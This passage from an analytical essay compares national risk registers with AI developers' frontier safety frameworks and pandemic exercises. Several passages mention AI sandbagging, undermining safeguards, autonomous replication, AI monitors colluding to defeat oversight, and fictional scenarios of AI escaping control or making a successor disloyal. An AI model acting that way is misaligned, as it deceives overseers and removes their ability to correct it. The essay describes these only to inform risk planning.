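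The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register has 95 entries. A pandemic has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. A destructive cyberattack on a water company is in the same likelihood band but has a moderate impact score, which allows for up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

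The government chooses a representative set of dangers to plan for instead of trying to list every one. In line with all-hazards planning, it builds stockpiles and expert teams that would help in an emergency, whatever its cause.

### Where the UK places AI

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. In that edition, the UK government (2023) narrowed the ranked list to acute risks, meaning discrete events that may need an emergency response, to make the list more useful to emergency planners. It assigned chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over years, to a separate process. It classed AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

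The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It does not score them for likelihood and impact, because the government considered probabilistic methods less effective for lasting, systemic problems. The government instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and a shrinking income tax base, but also cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons.

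Some of these dangers would arrive suddenly. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next national risk register would include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot promptly stop it. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A few months earlier he had given a similar answer about climate tipping points, saying that the national register was for discrete events likely within two to five years (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025).

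The July 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk and describes it as making cyberattacks faster and easier. The government added seven risks that month, according to Defence Online (2026). They include widespread digital failure, interference in the democratic process, and cyberattacks on data, water and police systems. Loss of control over AI is not among the additions the guide describes.

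This arrangement classifies AI by cause, although the register otherwise classifies risks by event. A loss of control over AI that disabled computer networks would clearly need an emergency response, so it would be acute by the government's definition. The register already covers failures of power and communications, whatever their cause, and that would help planners deal with the damage. But those who rely on the national register would have no scenario for a cause that keeps acting while they respond.

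### OpenAI's criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The top band of the British scale starts just above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds, so an event could count as a national catastrophe and still be too small for the framework. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

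The company tracks an ability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm could reach the size given above.
- **Net new:** Without frontier AI, the same kind of actor could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, using the tools of about 2021.
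- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or it would become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired this list. Unlike the British register, it involves no estimate of likelihood. A danger needs only a credible pathway to qualify, which makes sense for dangers with no history but gives OpenAI no way to rank those that qualify.

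Three "tracked categories" met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI tests for these before each major release and prepares safeguards.

Five "research categories" did not qualify, but OpenAI promised to study them further. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in this group largely because the company cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI considered its threat models too immature for long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (a model surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources). The remaining two, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards, matter mainly because they could defeat the protections against all the other dangers.

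### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model would have reached the top level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and did not make it a research category. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risks did not fit its criteria. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

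The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that ordinary propaganda calls for a response from society, but could not see how society would cope with a model at the old top level. OpenAI had not said which criterion persuasion failed, and Mowshowitz concluded that it must be "instantaneous or irremediable". He conceded that this criterion is sensible, since people can deal later with a harm they can still repair. But persuasion might remove their wish to repair it. People influenced by a sufficiently persuasive model would see no reason to stop using it, and the model might even convince its testers that it was harmless.

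No model was known to have such an ability in 2025. That would have been a good reason to make persuasion a research category, since OpenAI created those categories for dangers it could not yet model or measure well. Its decision to leave persuasion out of them is therefore harder to defend than its decision to stop tracking persuasion.

Mowshowitz also regretted that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", which the earlier framework had treated as a separate category. OpenAI would now revise the framework when a new danger became known. Overlooking a danger is more serious under this framework than in the British system, because OpenAI ties its safeguards to particular abilities, whereas a stockpile or a rescue team can help in an emergency that nobody foresaw.

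Other developers' lists overlap with OpenAI's but differ in some categories. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, and kept cyber operations under review without a formal threshold. Google DeepMind tracked CBRN weapons, cyberattack and AI research, and in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, much the same danger as the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

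OpenAI has since brought the subject back in response to European rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An incident just over that threshold would have only a moderate impact on the British scale. But the damage still has to come from one incident, so a slow change in what millions of people believe would be difficult to count.

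### Three dangers compared

Comparing cyberattack, persuasion and job loss shows the effect of the five criteria. OpenAI has published decisions on the first two. Job loss is not in any of its categories, so the job loss column applies OpenAI's wording to it.

| Criterion | AI-assisted cyberattack | Mass persuasion | Gradual job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. A model finds unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids and exploits them. | Yes. A model holds private conversations with millions of voters. | Yes. Employers stop hiring as models take over office work. |
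| Measurable | Yes. Testers can let a model attack practice networks. | Partly. Experiments can detect changed opinions, but not what people will do later. | Partly. Testers can compare models with office workers, but hiring depends on much else. |
| Severe | Yes, if many systems fail together. | Uncertain. Deaths or damage would depend on how people acted on their new beliefs. | Possibly. Lost income could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. |
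| Net new | Yes. Attacks on this scale once needed large skilled teams. | Arguably. Propaganda is old, but a personal conversation with every voter is not. | Arguably. Machines have replaced workers before, but rarely in so many occupations at once. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Services stop at once. | No, if society can correct the effects later. | No. The losses build up over years, and governments can respond. |
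| Result | Tracked | Excluded | Excluded |

Cyberattack easily meets the criteria for a danger to plan for. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's preparedness framework. Given suitable tools, it could find unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had listed cybersecurity as a category since 2023, so it had tests and a threshold ready. The list may soon change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

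Mass persuasion most clearly fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, and perhaps the severity criterion. OpenAI had already tested models for persuasion and rated GPT-4o at medium risk in 2024, so measurement was not the main obstacle. The exclusion depends on the belief that a misled public could later recover, which Mowshowitz disputes.

Gradual job loss also fails the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because retraining, unemployment benefits and tax changes are all feasible remedies. Only governments can adopt most of these, but a harm counts as remediable if a remedy is feasible, even if nobody has agreed to provide it or is preparing it. Severity is harder to settle, because the framework does not specify whether gains to employers and customers would offset workers' lost wages.

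A danger can qualify even if it develops slowly. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which might build up over months, because the company could lose the ability to oversee its systems before it had time to catch up. Anyone who wanted to add persuasion or job loss would likewise have to argue that the damage could not be undone past some point.

### Slow harm and the case for a short list

The British government and OpenAI wrote their rules for different purposes, but both sets of rules exclude harm that builds up slowly. Preparedness works best when there is a recognisable moment when people must act, such as a flood warning or a test result, and there is no such moment when job losses are spread over ten years and thousands of employers.

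Lakoff's criticism that pandemic planning overlooks poverty, bad housing and poor access to care applies here, and the British government has partly conceded it. In the foreword to the government's analysis of chronic risks, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that underinvestment in public services and a long failure to address inequality had undoubtedly worsened the impact of COVID-19. A planner who ignored these chronic problems would therefore have misjudged the emergency too. Departments must now show how chronic risks affect acute ones whenever they update the register. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026) still concentrates on infectious diseases, environmental hazards and "other acute health emergencies".

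Critics of long-term risk narratives make a similar complaint about AI. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, responded that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and ignored harms already happening, including exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. A company could have an excellent plan for engineered pandemics and still cause all of these harms.

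Some people who make this complaint also argue that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the study did not test whether distraction occurs inside companies, where the list of tracked dangers affects how staff and money are allocated.

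Slow harm may also be catastrophic in its own right. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm over the next five years if current trends continued. The risks from inequality and unemployment and from the centralisation of power stayed above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures. These results are partly due to the definition of catastrophe, which included losses above $100 billion. A fairly small rise in unemployment could cost a large economy that much. Even so, the experts put unemployment in the same range as weapons and cyberattacks, while OpenAI's criteria separate them completely.

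Defenders of a short list reply that other laws and policies already cover slow harms. Governments run employment services, tax systems and elections, with powers that no AI company has or should have. A short list is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company tested a model's ability to help make a pathogen and whether the promised safeguards were working. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a release will raise unemployment, and a promise to prevent "harm to society" would be so vague that it would be nearly impossible to break. California's law already pushes companies toward vague promises, and a longer list might add to that pressure.

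The point about enforcement is persuasive, but the claim that somebody else covers the harm needs checking in each case. It is partly true for persuasion. Britain has a criminal offence of foreign interference, and a minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a UK Parliament committee that there was a significant case for applying it to a recent campaign by automated accounts, but members were still asking which department was responsible. The 2026 register now includes interference in the democratic process, from attacks on election systems to the deterioration of online information. An election has a date, candidates and equipment to protect, so officials could treat part of a diffuse problem as an event they know how to plan for.

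The UK government's analysis calls it crucial to monitor AI's influence on employment, but its example mitigations for AI are the AI Security Institute, a health service laboratory and a cybersecurity research programme, none of which would help workers who lose their jobs.

A drafter can keep the enforceable list short and still record, for each excluded danger, the criterion it failed, the body that is supposed to deal with it, and the evidence that would reopen the decision. For persuasion, that evidence might be a model that changes people's minds far more reliably than a skilled human campaigner. For job loss, the drafter would first have to find a body willing to be listed as responsible.

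## Writing scenarios and rehearsing them

Once planners have a list of dangers, they describe at least one event for each in enough detail to test a plan against it. For example, a hospital manager given a scenario in which a third of the nurses are ill and the vaccine is still months away can count beds, masks and staff and see what is missing. A general instruction to prepare for a pandemic is too vague for this kind of check. A scenario can be useful even if it never happens, but its details determine which shortages people find.

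### From a description to a test

The US National Planning Scenarios are the most systematic example of the method. After the 2001 attacks, the White House's Homeland Security Council had officials write fifteen scenarios, and a first version circulated in 2004. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear explosion in a city, an anthrax release and food contamination. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Each scenario included a timeline, assumptions, an estimate of deaths and damage, and a description of what responders would have to do.

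Planners then used the fifteen scenarios to draw up about 1,600 tasks, and used the tasks to identify about three dozen capabilities, such as treating a sudden surge of patients. A capability that many scenarios required was a strong candidate for funding, whichever disaster came first. This procedure put all-hazards planning into practice, although twelve of the fifteen scenarios were attacks, which reflected the worries of 2004.

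Planners also choose how severe to make a scenario. In their influenza scenario, American planners assumed that 15 per cent of people would fall ill and about 87,000 would die. British planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and 750,000 would die, in a country with about a fifth as many people. If a scenario is mild, hospitals may never fail in it, and officials given a very severe one can conclude that nothing they do will help.

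An exercise uses the scenario to test a plan. Organisers describe the opening situation and then release further news at planned moments, such as a hospital running out of ventilators or two ministers giving conflicting advice. In a tabletop exercise, participants sit together and talk through their decisions. In a command-post exercise, they work through their usual chains of command, so observers can also see whether messages reach the right people. Afterwards, the organisers compare what people did with what the plan required. The UK government's *Exercising Best Practice* includes a template for post-exercise reports, which gives rehearsing staff in crisis procedures and finding the parts of a plan that need changing as typical objectives.

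The format of an exercise limits what it can find. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to close schools, but not whether a warehouse can deliver masks to 200 hospitals by Friday, because participants will accept someone's word that it can.

### The reasonable worst case

British planners call the bad but plausible event behind each entry in the national risk register a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Officials group similar dangers together and write one such scenario to represent the group. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, examined how this worked for infectious disease. The national risk assessments had only two scenarios for it, which looked like this in 2019:

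| Scenario | People ill | Deaths | Assumed effect of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 32.8 million, half the population | 820,000 | None |
| A new infectious disease other than influenza | 2,000 | 200 | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

COVID-19 fell between the two. It was a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, and tracing contacts might have slowed it if Britain could have traced enough of them. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build that ability, because nothing reduced the spread in the first and a small tracing team was enough in the second.

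The Inquiry found that Britain had relied too heavily on the influenza scenario, and that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. The second error grew out of officials' defensible decision to leave countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. The scenario's death toll was therefore a reasonable estimate of deaths without intervention, but planners came to treat it as the number of deaths they would have to manage. They worked on staff absence, hospital overflow and the handling of bodies. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for disease control, planned to test and trace contacts for a few hundred cases at most, and Britain had to build mass testing during the pandemic.

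South Korea shows that there was an alternative. After a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus, it built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used them in January 2020.

The officials responsible had a reasonable defence. Experts across the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, said her staff lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" accepted the criticism about prevention, because a country also needs a practical plan for when prevention fails.

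These arguments justify having the influenza scenario, but not relying on it almost exclusively. The figures for the other scenario came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The government's expert committee on pathogens had said that an event of that size was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department used the figures but left out this caveat. Adding a scenario for a pandemic of a new respiratory disease would have cost little compared with building a testing system in an emergency. The Inquiry concluded that such a pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

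The Inquiry also found that the scenarios left out the side effects of the response itself, which nobody had assessed. Lockdown later accounted for part of a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. The risk assessments also paid little attention to people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health, which supports Lakoff's criticism of preparedness. From 2008 to 2019 they repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and doubts that it existed.

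The Inquiry recommended replacing the single worst case with a range of scenarios. In March 2026, the UK government replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. In its plan for England, the UK government (2026) promised tested response plans for the five main routes by which diseases spread. Planners have yet to deal as thoroughly with overlapping events. In *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) criticised British plans for treating a power cut, a cyberattack or a water shortage as separate crises when several could happen together.

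### Four pandemic exercises and their aftermath

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic had rehearsed for pandemics many times before 2020. The exercises exposed weaknesses, but these usually went unfixed.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organisations ran the Dark Winter exercise over two days in June 2001 at an air force base near Washington. Former officials played the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. In three meetings, they responded to two weeks of a simulated smallpox outbreak that began with attacks in three states. They had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. By the last meeting, the simulated outbreak had reached 16,000 cases in 25 states and killed 1,000 people.

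In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), the organisers Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby reported that the players ran short of vaccine and reliable information, hospitals could not cope, and state and federal leaders disagreed about who could restrict travel. Critics objected that the script had each patient infect ten others, far more than in most historical outbreaks, which made failure almost certain.

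The vaccine shortage was the weakness that the government fixed. After the anthrax letters that autumn, it ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But in 2003, when officials hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers, fewer than 40,000 volunteered. The vaccine had known side effects, and nobody had smallpox at the time.

**Exercise Cygnus** tested Britain's influenza plans over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from thirteen government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of public services that plan for emergencies in their areas. They acted out four meetings of the government's crisis committee, COBR. According to the UK government's *Annex B*, the scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could affect half the population and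 cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Ministers had ordered a vaccine but did not yet have it.

Because Cygnus started in week seven, the players never practised stopping the virus. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) confirms that the organisers did not design the exercise to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. The exercise did show that hospitals, social care and mortuary services could not expand enough, and the organisers judged British preparedness "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

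Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, had covered part of what Cygnus left out. In its scenario, three imaginary patients with MERS became 50 cases with 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before, and discussed using hotels to isolate people who were ill or had been exposed. They agreed on twelve actions, including a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department never assigned these actions to anyone. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, no one in the department considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that spread like influenza.

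The follow-up to Cygnus was better organised but also stalled. In February 2017 ministers asked for work on several kinds of pandemic and on keeping non-essential workers at home. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left both out of its work plan. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Five months later the government announced that it had "taken forward" actions on all 22, which did not necessarily mean they were finished. Some preparations did help. Officials had drafted an emergency bill, and the work on leaving the EU had brought in about 15,000 extra staff and better knowledge of supply chains.

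Crimson Contagion was the American equivalent. The US health department ran it between January and August 2019 with other federal agencies, twelve states, dozens of local health departments and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza strain from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. According to a draft report that the New York Times published in March 2020, agencies did not know which of them was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not make enough masks and medicines for itself.

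Almost none of this had changed when COVID-19 arrived. The final report was dated January 2020, the month of the first confirmed American case. The government could not have built mask factories in five months, but it could have settled who would be in charge. In March the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA, although the division of work between those two agencies had confused the players in the exercise.

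Exercise Pegasus was Britain's first exercise on this scale after COVID-19. Marsh, in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, briefed the board of NHS England on the plans. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes the scenario, an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. Participants faced it on three days in September and October 2025. The organisers had learned from Cygnus. The three days covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, so this time participants had to try to stop it. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for 2026.

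A minister told the House of Lords that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase of the pandemic exercise and that the organisers consulted 2,000 members of the public (Hansard, *Thursday 15th January 2026*, 2026). Baroness Finn objected that three separate days could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister replied mostly with a different point, that exercises make sure the right people know one another.

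Pegasus revealed uncertainty about who makes which decisions, especially in local government. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* had already reported that seventeen local resilience forums complained about inconsistent guidance and scarce resources after taking part in a preparatory tabletop exercise, Solaris. The UK government has since promised to clarify departments' responsibilities and review its guidance to local services. Lord Scriven told the Lords that local forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

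It is too early to say that these weaknesses have been fixed. The Inquiry had asked governments to publish a report within three months of every exercise and an action plan stating who would do what within six months. The government scheduled the full Pegasus report for winter 2026, about a year after the three main phases. The delay is partly due to waiting for the recovery phase, but it doesn't help local officials who need to fix problems from October 2025.

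### Threat models as scenarios

AI developers use threat models where emergency planners use planning scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how large developers in this industry body, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do threat modeling, which they adapted from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how AI could contribute, or start from something an AI model can do and ask who could misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches, with help from outside experts, forecasts, historical cases and tabletop exercises.

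A finished threat model specifies an actor, the tasks the actor must complete, the model abilities that would help and the other tools required. For biological misuse, the actor might be a small group with some scientific training and no state support. The group would have to make a plan, obtain materials, produce an agent, prepare it for use and release it. At each stage, analysts ask what the group could do unaided, how much a model would add and who might notice. Testers use the answers to decide which abilities to measure, including in uplift trials. Analysts can also use them to identify defences outside the AI company. For example, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which may stop a group that has already received good advice from a model.

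Invented numbers show how the stages combine. Suppose the group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of five stages, and success at one stage does not change the chances at the next. Its chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3 per cent.

Now suppose that an AI model raises the chance at two of the stages to 80 per cent. The total becomes

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 per cent.

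Help with two stages has multiplied the group's chance of success by about two and a half, although it will still probably fail. By the same calculation, a defence that cuts the chance of success at any one stage from 50 to 10 per cent makes the whole plan five times less likely to succeed.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage is valid only if the stages are independent, and they seldom are. A group's skill, money and patience are likely to affect its chances at every stage. If half of all groups have a 90 per cent chance at each stage and the other half have a 10 per cent chance, the average at each stage is still 50 per cent. But the stronger groups complete all five stages 59 per cent of the time and the weaker groups almost never do, so the average chance of success is about 30 per cent, about ten times the result of multiplying the averages.

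Dependence also changes the estimate of uplift. If the model raises the weak groups' chances at two stages from 10 to 70 per cent but does not help the able groups, the average at those stages rises from 50 to 80 per cent, as before. The overall chance stays close to 30 per cent, however, because the weak groups still usually fail at the other three stages. An experiment that measured only average improvement on two tasks could not distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which the overall chance more than doubled.

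The calculation is also wrong if it ignores repeated attempts. If a group can try each stage three times, with a 50 per cent chance on each try, it has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting through any one stage and a 51 per cent chance of completing all five. A model that explained why the last attempt failed would make the next one more likely to succeed. Groups can also switch to a different route when one is blocked, so the overall danger can be high even if the estimate for one pathway is low.

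Defences can also depend on each other. If two monitoring systems each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If the same disguise fools both, they will still miss one in ten, and the second adds nothing. The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* raises this problem for AI systems that watch other AI systems. Adding monitors improves the chance of catching a misbehaving model unless the monitors collude, in which case it is useless. The author believes that current models do not collude.

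Threat models for loss of control are less developed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that harmful autonomous behaviour by AI has no historical precedents, unlike the misuse of weapons and computers. Such behaviour is also harder to divide into fixed stages, since a capable system could choose a route the analysts had not written down.

A threat model usually ends at the moment of harm, where most emergency planning scenarios begin. It helps a company find places to interrupt an attack, but does not show whether anybody could cope if the attack succeeded. A company that writes only threat models may never find out who would warn hospitals, or who could shut down a system running on somebody else's computers. British influenza planning had the opposite weakness, because it focused on coping with a pandemic and gave less attention to interrupting one.

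### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Governments and research institutes have begun to rehearse how they would respond to AI incidents. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than fifty specialists from government agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through an attack involving an AI system. A second exercise followed that autumn at Scale AI's San Francisco offices, with a scenario set in the financial sector.

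The main difficulty was sharing information. A company that discovers an attack on its model has to decide what to tell competitors and the government, and when, while its lawyers worry about liability. CISA used the exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, that describes what companies can report voluntarily and what the agency will do with that information. This fix was quick and specific, but the exercises were narrow. They treated an AI system as software that somebody attacks or misuses, so they did not test what officials would do if the system itself was the problem.

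RAND's "Day After" games use a format that Roger Molander and colleagues developed there in the 1990s, first for nuclear crises and later for cyberwar. Players face a future crisis, then a worse stage of it, and finally return to the present to discuss what the government should do now to prepare. In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, which RAND described in 2025, players acted as senior members of the National Security Council after cyberattacks had disrupted infrastructure and killed people in the United States. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own was responsible.

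The players found it hard to choose a response before they knew who or what was attacking. Retaliation might deter a state, but it would be pointless against an AI system and could start a war with a country that had done nothing. RAND recommended faster ways of identifying the source of an attack, sturdier infrastructure, and plans and lines of communication agreed in advance. Sturdier infrastructure helps whatever the cause, so a government can start work on it without settling how likely an AI revolt is.

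*Intelligence Rising*, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, covers a longer period, with players leading governments and AI companies through several years of development. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In these games, races between the players were destabilising, agreements between countries were important but fragile, and AI companies' security against theft often mattered a great deal.

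All of these results should be interpreted with care. Players know that nobody will really die, and the organisers' rules make some outcomes easier to reach than others. For example, players will race if the game rewards being first. An exercise provides good evidence that a procedure is missing or that two officials each believe the other is in charge, but only weak evidence about what China or an advanced AI system would do, because the people playing those parts are guessing.

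### How a vivid scenario narrows attention

Detail makes a scenario easier to rehearse but also makes it seem more probable than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher estimate, although any flood caused by a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America. The earthquake gave the flood a cause, which made it easier to imagine. A threat model with five well-described stages can have the same effect, even though each added stage makes the whole sequence less likely.

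The anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash is more favourable to scenarios. In *Uncertainty by Design* (2022) she studied Israel's national emergency exercises, health exercises at the World Health Organization, and scenarios for the future of energy. She argues that scenarios, used well, make people practise dealing with uncertainty, and are not meant to predict the future or reduce uncertainty about it. When Israeli organisations acted out a scripted emergency, their responses created problems that the scriptwriters had not foreseen, and participants had to deal with those too. On this view, the parts of an exercise that depart from the script are the most valuable.

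Her account fits Exercise Alice, whose participants moved from discussing a few hospital patients to considering mass quarantine, but it fits British planning as a whole less well. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, warned that people might mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. However much participants improvise, the lesson is lost if officials then buy equipment and write guidance only for the scripted event.

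Vivid scenarios can be useful. Dark Winter probably impressed officials in Washington more than a table of hospital capacity would have, and the government bought vaccine within months. But that purchase closely matched the scenario's story, and the less dramatic problems of hospital staffing and divided authority remained.

Popular AI scenarios may have a similar effect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one AI system that escapes and creates a virus to make humans dependent on it. In *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build the next until one deliberately makes its successor disloyal. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, whose author works at OpenAI and Harvard, treats the second scenario as more realistic because it needs no sudden jump in ability. But the author guesses that if AI turns out badly, the result will most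 likely be a "hot mess" in which many failures add up and no single event is to blame.

That guess has no data behind it, and a "hot mess" is almost impossible to rehearse. The essay is more useful when it points out that a measure that helps in one scenario may do harm in another. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted firms would make misuse harder. Someone who had only the terrorist in mind would not notice that it would also give those governments and firms great power over everyone else, which is a different bad scenario in the same essay.

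### Testing a set of scenarios

A reader who has to judge a set of scenarios, from a government or an AI company, can put these questions to it.

- **Does the plan survive a change of cause?** Replace the influenza virus with a coronavirus, or the terrorist with a careless employee. If the plan collapses, it was a plan for one story.
- **When does each story start?** At least one should begin while people can still prevent the harm, and at least one after prevention has failed. For an AI developer, the second might open with a copy of the model already in a stranger's hands.
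- **Which countermeasures do the numbers assume?** An estimate of deaths or damage means little unless its authors state whether anyone was trying to reduce them, and how well that worked.
- **What does the response break?** Shutting down a widely used AI service might stop an attack and also stop the hospitals and banks that rely on it.
- **Who is worst off?** The average household and the average company are rarely the ones that fail first.
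- **Which stages share a cause?** Where a threat model multiplies probabilities, its authors should recalculate for a highly skilled attacker, for repeated attempts, and for defences that fail together.
- **Does a fix for one scenario worsen another?** Compare each proposed measure with the whole set, including at least one scenario written by somebody who disagrees with the organisation's view of the danger.
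- **What happened to the last list of weaknesses?** Each one should have a named person responsible, a deadline and some proof of repair, such as a delivery that arrived or a second exercise that the organisation passed.

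## Setting thresholds for action

Scenarios help planners find what is missing from their preparations, but planners also need a threshold to know when to act. For example, a town council might decide to evacuate the streets near a river when the gauge at the bridge reads five metres. Councillors can debate the figure in advance, weighing the risk of evacuating needlessly against the risk of evacuating too late, so that during a flood someone only has to read the gauge.

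The flood gauge makes a good threshold because anyone can read it, water rises there before it reaches the houses, and a higher reading nearly always means greater danger. The council has also decided who gives the order and what people do next. Thresholds for pandemics and AI are seldom this good because the signs officials can read early tend to be poor guides to the eventual harm, and by the time they can measure the harm itself, it may be too late to prevent much of it.

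### The six pandemic phases

In April 2009, as a new influenza virus was spreading in Mexico, the WHO updated its guidelines on pandemic phases. Phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that circulated mainly in animals and caused at most scattered human cases. The WHO would move to phase 4 when a virus spread between people and caused outbreaks in a community, to phase 5 when this happened in two countries in one WHO region, and to phase 6 when it happened in a second region too. The phases were based on where a virus was spreading, regardless of how ill it made people.

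The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified the virus, a strain of H1N1, in mid-April. By the end of the month the WHO had moved from phase 3 to phase 5 of the scale, and on 11 June it declared phase 6, according to *The first influenza pandemic of the 21st century*. The WHO then considered the disease about as severe as seasonal influenza, except that young and healthy people seemed to suffer more than usual, according to the review *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*.

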